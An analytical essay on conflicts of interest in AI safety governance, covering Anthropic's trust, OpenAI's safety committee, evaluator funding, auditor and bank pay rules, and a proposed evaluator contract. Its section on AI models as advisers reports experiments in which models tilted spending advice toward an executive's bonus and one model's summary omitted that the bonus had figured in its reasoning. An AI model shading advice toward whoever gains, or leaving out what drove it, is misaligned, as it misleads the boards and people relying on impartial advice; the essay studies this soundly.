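The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan also chairs the pay committee. This overlap could be useful because it would make it easy to reduce an executive's award after a careless release. But Narasimhan also runs the drug company Novartis, and part-time directors have to rely heavily on what the AI developer's staff write.

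Anthropic's directors do not necessarily decide whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier says he has not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on this decision. Under the company's safety policy, the board usually learns of such decisions only afterwards.

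### Changing or ending the trust

The trust gets its power from a class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove directors but no claim on profits. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and gave itself ways to undo it. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without their consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust became more powerful.

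For years, outsiders could not judge how strong this override was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post, raised the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would immediately see that the trust had no real power. A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

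The prospectus shows that the founders and employees who can together overrule the trust mostly have a large financial interest in the company. They might well side with the trustees in a real emergency, since many joined because they worry about AI. But the trustees would have to persuade them when stopping a release was most expensive.

An override also has legitimate uses. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) defend what they call Anthropic's "kill switch" by citing Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In their view, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. Trustees who choose their own successors could similarly stray from their mission over decades, and without an override nobody could replace them.

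The power that lets founders and staff remove foolish trustees also lets them remove honest ones. Requiring them to publish their reasons and wait three months before overruling the trust would help separate the two cases. They could still remove incompetent trustees, but they could not remove a trustee quickly to save a launch.

The trust should become stronger once most of the founders have left and their special voting share has ended. thezvi expects it to run the company from then on, but thinks this will happen well after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. The trustees will share power with the founders during the years that probably matter most.

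### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation under the foundation's control. California's attorney general did not object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing.

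Delaware's attorney general also set conditions. The committee's chair cannot sit on the commercial company's board but may observe its meetings. Within a year, the foundation had to have a second director who was not on that board either. On safety and security matters, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

OpenAI has met the conditions about seats. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed another director, one of Anthropic's original trustees, who attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote. The condition about what directors may consider is harder to rely on, because it does not stop them from owning shares and the experiments on bias suggest that telling people to be impartial does very little.

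Nearly all the other foundation directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Jesse Fried worries instead about investors, arguing in Fortune (2026) that the foundation's directors are as free to act against them as the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 was. He doesn't expect anything drastic soon, because Altman picked the current directors, but thinks their successors may be less friendly. Altman's role in picking the current directors is also a reason to doubt that they would stand up to him over safety.

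Outsiders know much less about the committee members' finances than about those of Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, and the foundation's tax returns have to list what it pays its directors but not their personal investments. One publicly known outside interest is Kolter's role as co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses and has tested OpenAI's. This doesn't show that his judgment has suffered, and someone with that expertise is likely to have ties to the industry. Still, a rule like the one for Anthropic's trustees, with published pay and a ban on holding shares, would make the committee easier to trust.

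A committee member with no shares might also care about the foundation's wealth. The foundation, a charity that committee members help govern, owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. If halting a release cut that valuation by 10%, the stake would lose about $13 billion in value.

The committee also relies on OpenAI's staff and executives for information. If Murati and McCauley testified accurately, this is a serious weakness, because the committee can't use its right to halt a release if it hears about the problem afterwards.

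The independence of Anthropic's trustees from the share price is better documented than that of OpenAI's committee, but the trustees would have to replace directors to stop a release, which could happen before the new board met. OpenAI's committee can halt a release immediately. Combining Anthropic's rules on pay with OpenAI's power to halt a release would cost little and would be better than either arrangement.

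### An adviser on $1 a year

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023. To avoid a conflict of interest, he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity. If he recommended delaying a model and xAI's value fell by 10% as a result, he would lose no money, and if he resigned, he would give up only $1 a year.

Even when an adviser's pay is token, the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes and decides what the adviser sees. An adviser who took the role to make AI safer also risks losing influence over the company by resigning or criticising it in public. This pressure to stay and keep quiet may well be strongest on the advisers who care most about safety and think their advice is working.

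Researchers at other companies criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. Hendrycks said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not yet published the results. The tests may have been adequate, and his lack of a financial interest made his word more credible, but outsiders had no way to check it.

An adviser who earns a dollar from one company must also earn a living elsewhere, so it matters who else pays them. Hendrycks, like Kolter, helped to found Gray Swan. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and critics said that its testing requirements could bring Gray Swan business. He responded by giving up his stake. This cost him more than accepting $1 from xAI, and it dealt with a financial interest that his xAI contract would not have shown.

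The company gets a well-known safety adviser for almost nothing. The public benefits if the company follows the advice, but otherwise the arrangement mostly gives the company good publicity. An adviser could reduce this risk by getting the company to agree at the start that they may say publicly whether it consulted them before a release, even if the advice itself stays confidential.

### AI models as advisers

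*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) describes experiments that give some reason to doubt that an AI model is the ideal disinterested adviser, even though it draws no salary and owns no shares.

The researchers asked eight models from eight developers to advise a fictional company on whether to cut its spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income for the year reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above the target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half, where cutting a research programme or a marketing campaign could secure the bonus. A third decision, about buying equipment, had no effect on operating income and served as a control.

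Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models also received an instruction to be objective. Over 5,757 trials, they recommended larger cuts to research and marketing when the bonus was at stake, whoever they reported to:

| Model reports to | Increase in the recommended cut, as a share of the budget | On a $75,000 budget |
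|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 percentage points | $6,075 |
| Board | 3.5 percentage points | $2,625 |
| Outside auditor | 4.3 percentage points | $3,225 |

The bonus made no detectable difference to the decision about equipment. Some caution may be a sensible response to disappointing income, so the researchers focused on the gap between models that reported to the chief executive and those that reported to the auditor. The gap was 3.8 percentage points, or $2,850. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time.

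In a more convincing follow-up experiment, the models always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 percentage points when the chief executive would get the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive would. The decision and the shortfall were the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from whose bonus it was.

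In one trial, a model's written reasoning included the conclusion that ending the research programme would earn the bonus, followed by a statement that the bonus should not drive the decision. The model then recommended ending the programme, citing the loss of a key chemist and pressure on margins. Because a short summary always leaves things out, So and Imas don't claim that the model was hiding anything. But an executive or director who read only the summary would not have known that the bonus had come up.

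These results may not apply to the models AI developers now use. Three of the eight models tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed no significant effect, and all eight were older or smaller than the best models available when they were tested in April 2026. The experiments also concerned spending, and nobody appears to have run the same test with a risk report and an executive whose award depends on a launch, although it would be easy and cheap.

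Bias of this kind may be easier to fix in a model than in a person. A general instruction to identify conflicts of interest before recommending anything reduced the effect of the bonus by about a quarter, though the estimate was so uncertain that the instruction may have had no effect. When the instructions stated that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice, the effect fell from 9.7 percentage points to 1.9. By contrast, Spamann's reminder to law students that they were now neutral had no detectable effect. A developer can also leave executives' pay out of the documents a model reads, but it can't hide the incentive from human staff who own the same shares.

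Someone other than the executive whose bonus is at stake should write those instructions. A board could ask the same model the same question twice, once with the model acting as the executive's assistant and once as the board's, and investigate any difference between the answers.

### METR and its donors

METR, the nonprofit that analysed the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, refuses money from AI developers. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR states in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that names a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Developers do give it large amounts of free model use, which is worth a lot of money but matters more as access than as pay, because METR can hardly test models without it.

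In 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that Anthropic money reaches METR indirectly. He claimed that the Anthropic stake Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit helps fund the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. He found METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive and called for Congress to investigate. His post drew nearly five million views. Protos did not check whether his claims were true.

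Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Someone else objected that this missed the point, because Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

Both replies are relevant but incomplete. Moskovitz's reply addresses the charge that he is enriching himself, but it doesn't show that METR is independent, since a foundation with more money can give more away. Berger's reply concerns where the shares are held, but a donor can influence a grantee without giving it shares.

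The direct financial link appears very weak, on a rough calculation. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Suppose a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, so that the stake lost $386 million. If the nonprofit that owns the stake gives away 5% of its assets a year, and 1% of that goes to METR (these percentages are invented), METR would lose $193,000 a year. METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments in the six months before the allegation. It would be strange for its staff to falsify a report to avoid such a small loss.

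Personal connections could matter more. METR's staff, some of its donors and many people at Anthropic know each other, and a few are friends or relatives. An evaluator might hesitate to embarrass people whom a major donor respects, even if nobody mentioned money. The experiments on roles and gifts suggest that people can feel loyal without a financial reason. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to most of the small field of AI safety, and it is much weaker than the scheme to pump up share prices that Bass describes.

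METR could address some of the concern by publishing what share of its budget comes from each donor with a stake in an AI developer, and by capping that share.

METR's dependence on developers for access is harder to remove. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks of access to its employees and internal transcripts, far more than most outside evaluators get. But Anthropic chose the evaluator, agreed to the terms and can decide not to grant such access again. An evaluator that wants to return therefore has a reason to be tactful. Employees can also limit what METR learns by staying silent, and OpenAI's dismissals over contact with METR may have made silence more likely.

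### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could cause heavy pollution had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed that arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

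Under the ordinary system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of what the plant actually emitted. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but independent teams sent by the researchers found that 59% did. An honest auditor would probably have lost clients to a more lenient one.

In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams then repeated the measurements at some of the plants without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

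Auditors assigned to plants at random were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard than auditors hired by the plants. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants they had been assigned to. This largely rules out the explanation that the experiment attracted more honest people.

Plants in the experimental group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. More truthful reports helped because the regulator could act on them, and it was most likely to punish extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment its normal practice.

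The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment removed the auditor's need to please the client. The central fee kept plants from offering more money for a better result, and the repeat visits made lying risky. A developer or government that copied only one of these changes might get much less of the benefit.

Parts of the scheme would transfer to AI fairly easily. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and a public body could pay evaluators from it and assign them to models. This would answer the question about METR's donors, because METR would no longer need them for that work. Requiring developers to admit whichever evaluator the public body sent would also help with access.

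Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat because there are so few qualified evaluators. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, each developer will deal with the same people repeatedly and may hire some of them. Developers also have more reason than factories to protect secrets, so they would want to exclude evaluators with ties to a competitor.

The hardest part of pollution auditing to copy is checking the evaluators. A second team can check a reading by measuring the dust from the same chimney, but if two teams disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, nobody may know which is right. One substitute would be to test evaluators on models with deliberately planted dangers, mixed in with their real work where possible. Evaluators that kept missing the dangers would lose assignments, while those that kept finding them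 would build a record that no developer or donor could take away.

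## Rules for pay and conflicts of interest

Other professions have had the same problem as Gujarat's auditors for longer. American rules restrict what financial auditors may own, what services they may sell and which jobs they may take next. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in most large economies have also told banks how to pay the staff who take risks and the staff who oversee them. Some of these rules would suit an AI developer with small changes, but others would have almost no effect because they apply only when financial accounts are false.

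### Evaluators without shares

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, bars an American accounting firm from auditing a listed company if anyone on the audit team owns even one share in that company. The ban also covers shares owned by team members' spouses and dependants, the team's superiors in the firm, and the other partners in the lead partner's office. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, the firm also can't keep its audit client's books or design the client's accounting systems. Audit partners can't earn bonuses for selling the client other services.

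Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash would bring AI developers fairly close to the ban on auditors owning shares in their clients. Both measures remove a financial reason for leniency without anyone having to judge an individual's honesty. But the ban costs auditors little, because they never expected their clients to pay them in shares and can still invest in thousands of other companies.

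Evaluators who already own shares would have to sell them, but selling just after finding a dangerous fault could be insider trading, because other investors don't know about the fault. Employees of listed companies usually avoid this problem by fixing a schedule of sales in advance and not changing it, but they keep a stake until the schedule ends. Selling also brings forward the tax on any gains. US government officials who have to sell shares because of their job can postpone this tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Private employees can't, so a developer that orders its evaluators to sell may have to cover some of the cost.

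An evaluator who is banned from owning the developer's shares could still own shares in the company that supplies the developer's chips. The developer could also undermine the ban by moving evaluators to product teams after three years and giving them large share grants, since later evaluators would learn to expect the same. A waiting period before any such grant would help reduce this incentive.

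Diversified funds are a smaller concern, and the auditing rules mostly allow them. If Anthropic made up 2% of an index fund, an evaluator with $5 million in the fund would lose $10,000 from a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares. An evaluator with $8 million in Anthropic equity would lose $800,000 from the same fall.

### Who sets the evaluators' pay

Paying an evaluator in cash doesn't help much if the executive who wants the release also sets the evaluator's pay for next year. Banks had this problem with their control functions, such as risk and compliance, which check the units that earn the money. In its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, said that front-line business staff should have no influence over the pay of those who control risk. It also warned that paying control staff too little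 would attract weaker people and undermine the staff's authority.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's binding rules in *Control Functions* require a bank to pay its control staff enough to attract qualified people and to reward them for meeting their own function's objectives, whatever the performance of the businesses they control. The board's pay committee directly oversees what senior risk and compliance officers earn.

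Some evidence suggests that the standing of risk officers matters. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. This doesn't show that higher pay for risk officers made banks more cautious, because cautious banks may have chosen to pay them more.

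The British rule that separates a risk officer's pay from the trading desk's results would need a stricter reading at an AI developer. Risk officers usually still receive shares in the bank, which is tolerable at a bank with dozens of businesses because one desk's profits hardly affect the share price. A developer sells only a few models, so its evaluators oversee more or less the whole business. Taken literally, the rule would stop a developer from paying its evaluators in equity, although nobody wrote it with that in mind.

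Letting independent directors set evaluators' pay would require little beyond the directors' time. But a chief executive who can't change an evaluator's bonus may still choose who gets promoted and which team gets more chips, so the directors would need some say over those rewards too.

### Pay that comes late

Before 2008, a banker could collect a bonus for a deal years before the deal went wrong. Deferral holds back part of the reward until more is known, and malus lets the employer cancel that part if the work turns out badly. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) suggested that large banks defer 40 to 60% of variable pay for at least three years for senior staff and others who can expose the bank to serious risk, with a higher share for those at the very top. Staff also had to promise not to hedge, such as by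 insuring their deferred pay, because that would undo the incentive.

Britain adopted much tougher rules and has recently relaxed them. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, some senior managers used to wait up to seven years for the last of a bonus, and then another six to twelve months before they could sell shares they received. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum wait to four years. Banks now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. A manager with a £1 million bonus therefore waits for £468,000 of it, compared with £600,000 under the old rates.

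The regulator chose four years partly because, by its own figures, banks had in recent years discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years but less than half within three. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers. People might find a security flaw within weeks of a release, while a model that helps to train its successors could cause harm that nobody traces back to it for years.

European Union law also requires banks to defer 40 to 60% of variable pay for four or five years. Britain scrapped its bonus cap in 2023, but the EU still limits bonuses to one year's fixed pay, or two if shareholders agree. The EU rules may soon loosen. The European Commission published *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* in July 2026, and Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness* reports that the Commission plans to consider adjusting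 the pay rules for risk-takers, with draft laws due in early 2027.

### What happened to the bankers

Two studies of the 2008 crisis are often cited on opposite sides of the argument about bank pay. *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, found that from 2000 until the banks failed, the top five executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers from cash bonuses and share sales. This was far more than their shares had been worth in 2000. They lost heavily on the shares they still held at the end, but came out well ahead overall. Bebchuk and colleagues disputed the common assumption that the executives' losses proved pay wasn't to blame, but they didn't claim that pay had caused the risk-taking.

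Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz compared about a hundred American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). Banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crash and lost a great deal of money.

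The two findings are compatible, because executives can sell shares steadily for years without foreseeing a crash. The first supports deferring pay, since executives would have lost much more of their bonuses if they had left them in the bank. The second is a reason to be careful about deferring pay as shares, because a chief executive who sincerely believes in a strategy will keep the shares and pursue the strategy anyway.

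Anthropic's founders have to keep most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, but that doesn't correct an honest mistake about how dangerous a model is. Deferred cash that the company could cancel after a serious safety failure would be a better incentive, though it would do little to motivate people who already own $20 billion in shares.

### Cancelling pay and taking it back

A board can cancel unpaid compensation much more easily than it can claw back money it has already paid. The Financial Stability Board's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024) identified clawback as the hardest tool to apply. It found limited evidence that firms used clawback, partly because the court cases take years and embarrass the company. Many firms at a workshop held for the report considered clawback overrated. AI developers would face a further obstacle in California,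 where labour law generally bars employers from taking back wages they have paid.

Malus also depends on a board that is willing to use it. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank's pay committee knew about weaknesses in its risk management but decided not to cut executives' bonuses. The executives already earned less than their peers at other banks, and the committee feared they would leave. An AI developer whose competitors are trying to hire its best people would face the same pressure, and probably more of it.

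The United States requires listed companies to claw back some executive pay after accounting errors, but the requirement does not cover safety. Since late 2023, an SEC rule has obliged stock exchanges to impose it. A company that corrects a significant error in its published accounts must recover any excess pay that its executives received because of the wrong figures over the previous three years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. For example, if an executive received a $3 million bonus for reaching a profit target, and the corrected profit would have earned only $2 million, the company must recover $1 million.

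A release that kills people doesn't trigger the rule if the company's accounts remain accurate. The rule also covers only rewards that depend on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. It probably wouldn't cover the Amodeis' 2026 stock units, even after an accounting scandal, because the known condition on those units was the company's listing.

A developer could write its own safety trigger for canceling deferred pay, but the threat of losing a small deferred bonus won't deter much. Suppose a product manager can earn a $300,000 bonus by hiding a bad test result, and the company defers 40% of it. If there is a 70% chance that the truth comes out in time (the British banking figure) and a 50% chance that the board then acts, the manager's expected loss is only $42,000. The company could raise that loss to $700,000 by putting $2 million of the manager's deferred pay from all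 years at risk of cancellation. British banks can already do this, and they are expected to freeze the vesting of awards to people under investigation.

The power to cancel pay is also dangerous. OpenAI's old exit agreements worked because the company could threaten to cancel equity that people had already earned, and a loosely worded malus clause would let a developer make the same threat. The clause should name specific acts, such as hiding or falsifying test results, and exclude criticism of the company. Independent directors should decide when it applies. Staff who leave should keep their deferred pay on the same terms as those who stay, because otherwise deferral gives people another reason not to resign.

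Few developers will want to adopt pay rules before their competitors do. The Financial Stability Forum reported that people in banking were pessimistic about reforms that weren't industry-wide and global, since a bank acting alone would eventually have to match what its competitors paid. The recent changes in Britain and the EU suggest that countries face a similar pressure. AI developers recruit from an even smaller pool of people, so a rule that applied to all of them would be easier to keep than a voluntary one.

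### Stepping out of the decision

When a company can't or won't remove a conflict of interest, it can require recusal, which means the person with the conflict lets somebody else decide. OpenAI had an unusually strict written rule. When it set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission. OpenAI has since replaced that structure.

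Some directors with conflicts of interest left OpenAI's board, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Holden Karnofsky resigned in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman resigned in March 2023 because he had invested in other AI companies. Two more directors left that year, one of them to run for president, and the board shrank from nine members to six.

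These departures had a large and presumably unintended effect. Four directors were enough to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but a board of nine would have required five votes. Removing people with conflicts changes who holds power, and the remaining members may be easier to influence. In the earlier example of a five-member committee voting by secret ballot, the chief executive had to promise $1 million to each of three members. If two members recuse themselves, the chief executive needs only two of the remaining three, which reduces the total from $3 million to $2 million.

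Recusal works best when conflicts are rare. A director who owns part of a chip company can easily miss one meeting about buying its chips. But if everyone with equity stepped out of release decisions at Anthropic, the chief executive and probably the Responsible Scaling Officer could not take part. The people left to decide would lack much of the company's technical knowledge. Insiders could supply most of it by presenting the facts and answering questions, then leaving before the vote.

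William Saunders, who spent three years on safety research at OpenAI, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that decisions carrying a risk of disaster should at minimum involve people without a conflict of interest. He doubts that even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its dangers, because they have put so much into it. Saunders's rule is weaker than full recusal and far easier to adopt, but a single disinterested person among shareholders will achieve little without a veto or at least the right to delay.

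An executive can also recuse himself and still influence the result. Altman testified that he stayed out of the key discussions about companies he had invested in, but OpenAI's negotiators presumably knew about his stake in Helion. Elon Musk had a more extreme conflict when xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, because he was on both sides of the deal. Fan and Nguyen thought it unclear whether the terms were fair to both companies' shareholders. Even if Musk had recused himself, people who worked for him would have made the decision.

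### Telling the board

A board can't ask anyone to step aside if it doesn't know about the conflict. Listed American companies must disclose transactions of more than $120,000 in which the company takes part and a director, executive or close relative of either has a significant interest. This rule would normally cover a purchase of electricity from the chief executive's fusion company. It would not obviously cover Altman's gift to Brockman of a share in his family office, because OpenAI was not a party to it. If the gift was really pay for Brockman's work at OpenAI, a listed company might have had to report it under separate rules on executive pay, but executives could easily describe such a gift as an act of friendship.

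A developer could require directors, executives and evaluators to report any valuable benefit they give to or receive from each other, whatever the reason. They would also report outside investments in AI companies, suppliers and large customers. This would have few drawbacks apart from some loss of privacy. Innocent gifts would be easier to defend. People could still hide a gift by sending it through a relative or a trust, but that would break a clear rule.

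Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could only see briefly from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had a better look. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than those of the guessers who didn't know.

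The researchers thought advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and also exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Disclosure may also create social pressure. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

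Disclosure worked better in later experiments. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced biased advice when recipients could also penalise the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down a payment that would create a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to do so if they knew they would have to disclose the conflict.

A board is more like the participants in these later experiments than the ones guessing about coins. It deals with the same executives for years and can exclude or dismiss them, although directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may hesitate to do so. The company's lawyer could send each director a list of the conflicts before a vote, so that nobody has to announce their own or react to a colleague's announcement. Disclosing conflicts to customers and the public would probably help less, because outsiders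 have no good way to judge how far to discount a safety report written by shareholders.

### Changing sides

People who check a developer may hope to work for it later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits this conflict of interest in auditing. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The lead audit partner must also hand over after five years, which makes it harder for a friendship with the client to develop.

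American law lets auditors take jobs with their clients, but the audit firm can lose the client as a result. This approach is useful for AI because California, where most leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining another company. An evaluator such as METR therefore couldn't forbid its staff to join Anthropic. But Anthropic could promise not to hire anyone who had evaluated its models within the past year, or a regulator could refuse to accept an evaluation if someone who worked on it had since joined the developer.

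A cooling-off period would have delayed Anthropic's hiring of a serving trustee as an executive in August 2026. A one-year wait would mainly stop people from negotiating with a developer while they were still supposed to be checking it, and give colleagues time to review the departing person's recent decisions. A job with $10 million in equity would still be attractive after a year.

It isn't clear that hopes of a future job make people lenient. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers for *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Overall, the evidence suggested that lawyers who hoped to move to private practice pursued their cases more aggressively, probably to show their skill. But there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, and in cases where the defending law firm employed more former SEC staff. A person who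 evaluates AI systems could similarly impress a future employer by finding a fault that everyone else had missed, if the employer wants faults found.

Cooling-off periods can also discourage people from becoming evaluators in such a small field. A researcher may refuse a badly paid evaluation job if it means waiting a year to join their most likely next employer. The waiting period should therefore be short, and someone other than the developer could pay the most senior people while they wait. A similar rule in the other direction would stop people from evaluating a company they had just left, especially if they still owned its shares.

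### What AI developers have published

Ordinary company codes of conduct exist mainly to protect the company, so they do not solve this problem. Under such codes, an engineer must report a stake in a supplier because it might lead the engineer to act against the employer. An evaluator's shares in the employer give the evaluator a reason to favor the employer. Most companies would call this an alignment of interests, so the evaluator has nothing to report. As a listed company, Anthropic must have a public code of conduct, but a standard one would not treat employee equity as a conflict.

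OpenAI's charter, quoted by Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, makes a broader promise to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders". The charter gives no limits on shareholdings or procedures for enforcing this. OpenAI used to state in its tax filings that anyone could see its conflict-of-interest rules, but *Wired* reported in January 2024 that the company had refused to provide them. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the policy, apparently without publishing the text.

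As far as public documents show, the two companies compare with auditors and banks like this:

| | Auditors and banks | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | US audit teams may own none in a client | Trustees and outside reviewers of risk reports may own none; staff evaluators may | No published ban |
| Cancelling pay | UK banks can cancel deferred bonuses after misconduct or failures of risk management | Clawback after accounting corrections; no published safety trigger | Promise not to cancel vested equity; no published safety trigger |
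| Evaluators' pay | Bank boards' pay committees oversee senior risk officers' pay | No published rule | No published rule |
| Changing sides | One year between auditing a US company and running its finances | No published rule | No published rule |

Anthropic's strictest rules on financial interests apply to outsiders, who have less influence over releases than its executives do. These rules show that the company accepts the basic argument about such interests, so it would be natural to extend the rules to the staff who write the risk reports.

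Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen go further and want state law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board and arrange regular audits. Fan and Nguyen compare it with the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, and accept that it would impose costs on young companies that need money to build their models.

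This would improve on Anthropic's two-member committee, at least in expertise. But stock exchange rules usually allow a director who owns a lot of stock to count as independent, so the law would also have to specify what committee members may own. The committee would only make recommendations, which the rest of the board could ignore.

Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, is more sceptical of special structures such as OpenAI's former cap on the profits of investors and employees. Weiss points out that a cap does little to restrain a technology company that invests mainly to get early access to models, or a shareholder who profits through a supplier. Altman's and Brockman's outside investments show how profiting through a supplier might happen. A cap could even make shareholders less willing to spend on safety, since they would bear the cost now and get little of any later gain.

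Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from incompetence. A disinterested outsider may miss a danger that a company insider would see, and formal authority is less effective when someone else controls the company's money and computing power. The article concludes that such structures can also scare off investors and talented staff. That is a serious objection to capping everyone's profits, but a much weaker one to special terms for a few dozen evaluators.

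### A new contract for a head of evaluations

Take an invented head of evaluations who earns a salary of $1 million a year and has just received $8 million in equity, vesting over four years. At the current share price, the job pays $3 million a year. A developer could replace this package with the following terms:

- The salary stays at $1 million.
- Cash replaces the $2 million of equity that would have vested each year. The company pays $1.2 million of it immediately and defers $800,000 for four years, whether or not the person stays.
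- A supplement of $400,000 a year makes up for losing the chance that the shares will rise.
- Independent directors set the pay. They can cancel deferred cash only if the evaluator hid or falsified evidence.
- The evaluator receives $2 million if the company dismisses them without those directors' consent.
- The evaluator and their spouse own no shares in AI developers or their main suppliers, except through diversified funds.

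Over four years, the company's costs would be:

| | Old package | New package |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $4 million | $4 million |
| Equity, at the current price | $8 million | $0 |
| Cash paid immediately | $0 | $4.8 million |
| Deferred cash | $0 | $3.2 million |
| Supplement | $0 | $1.6 million |
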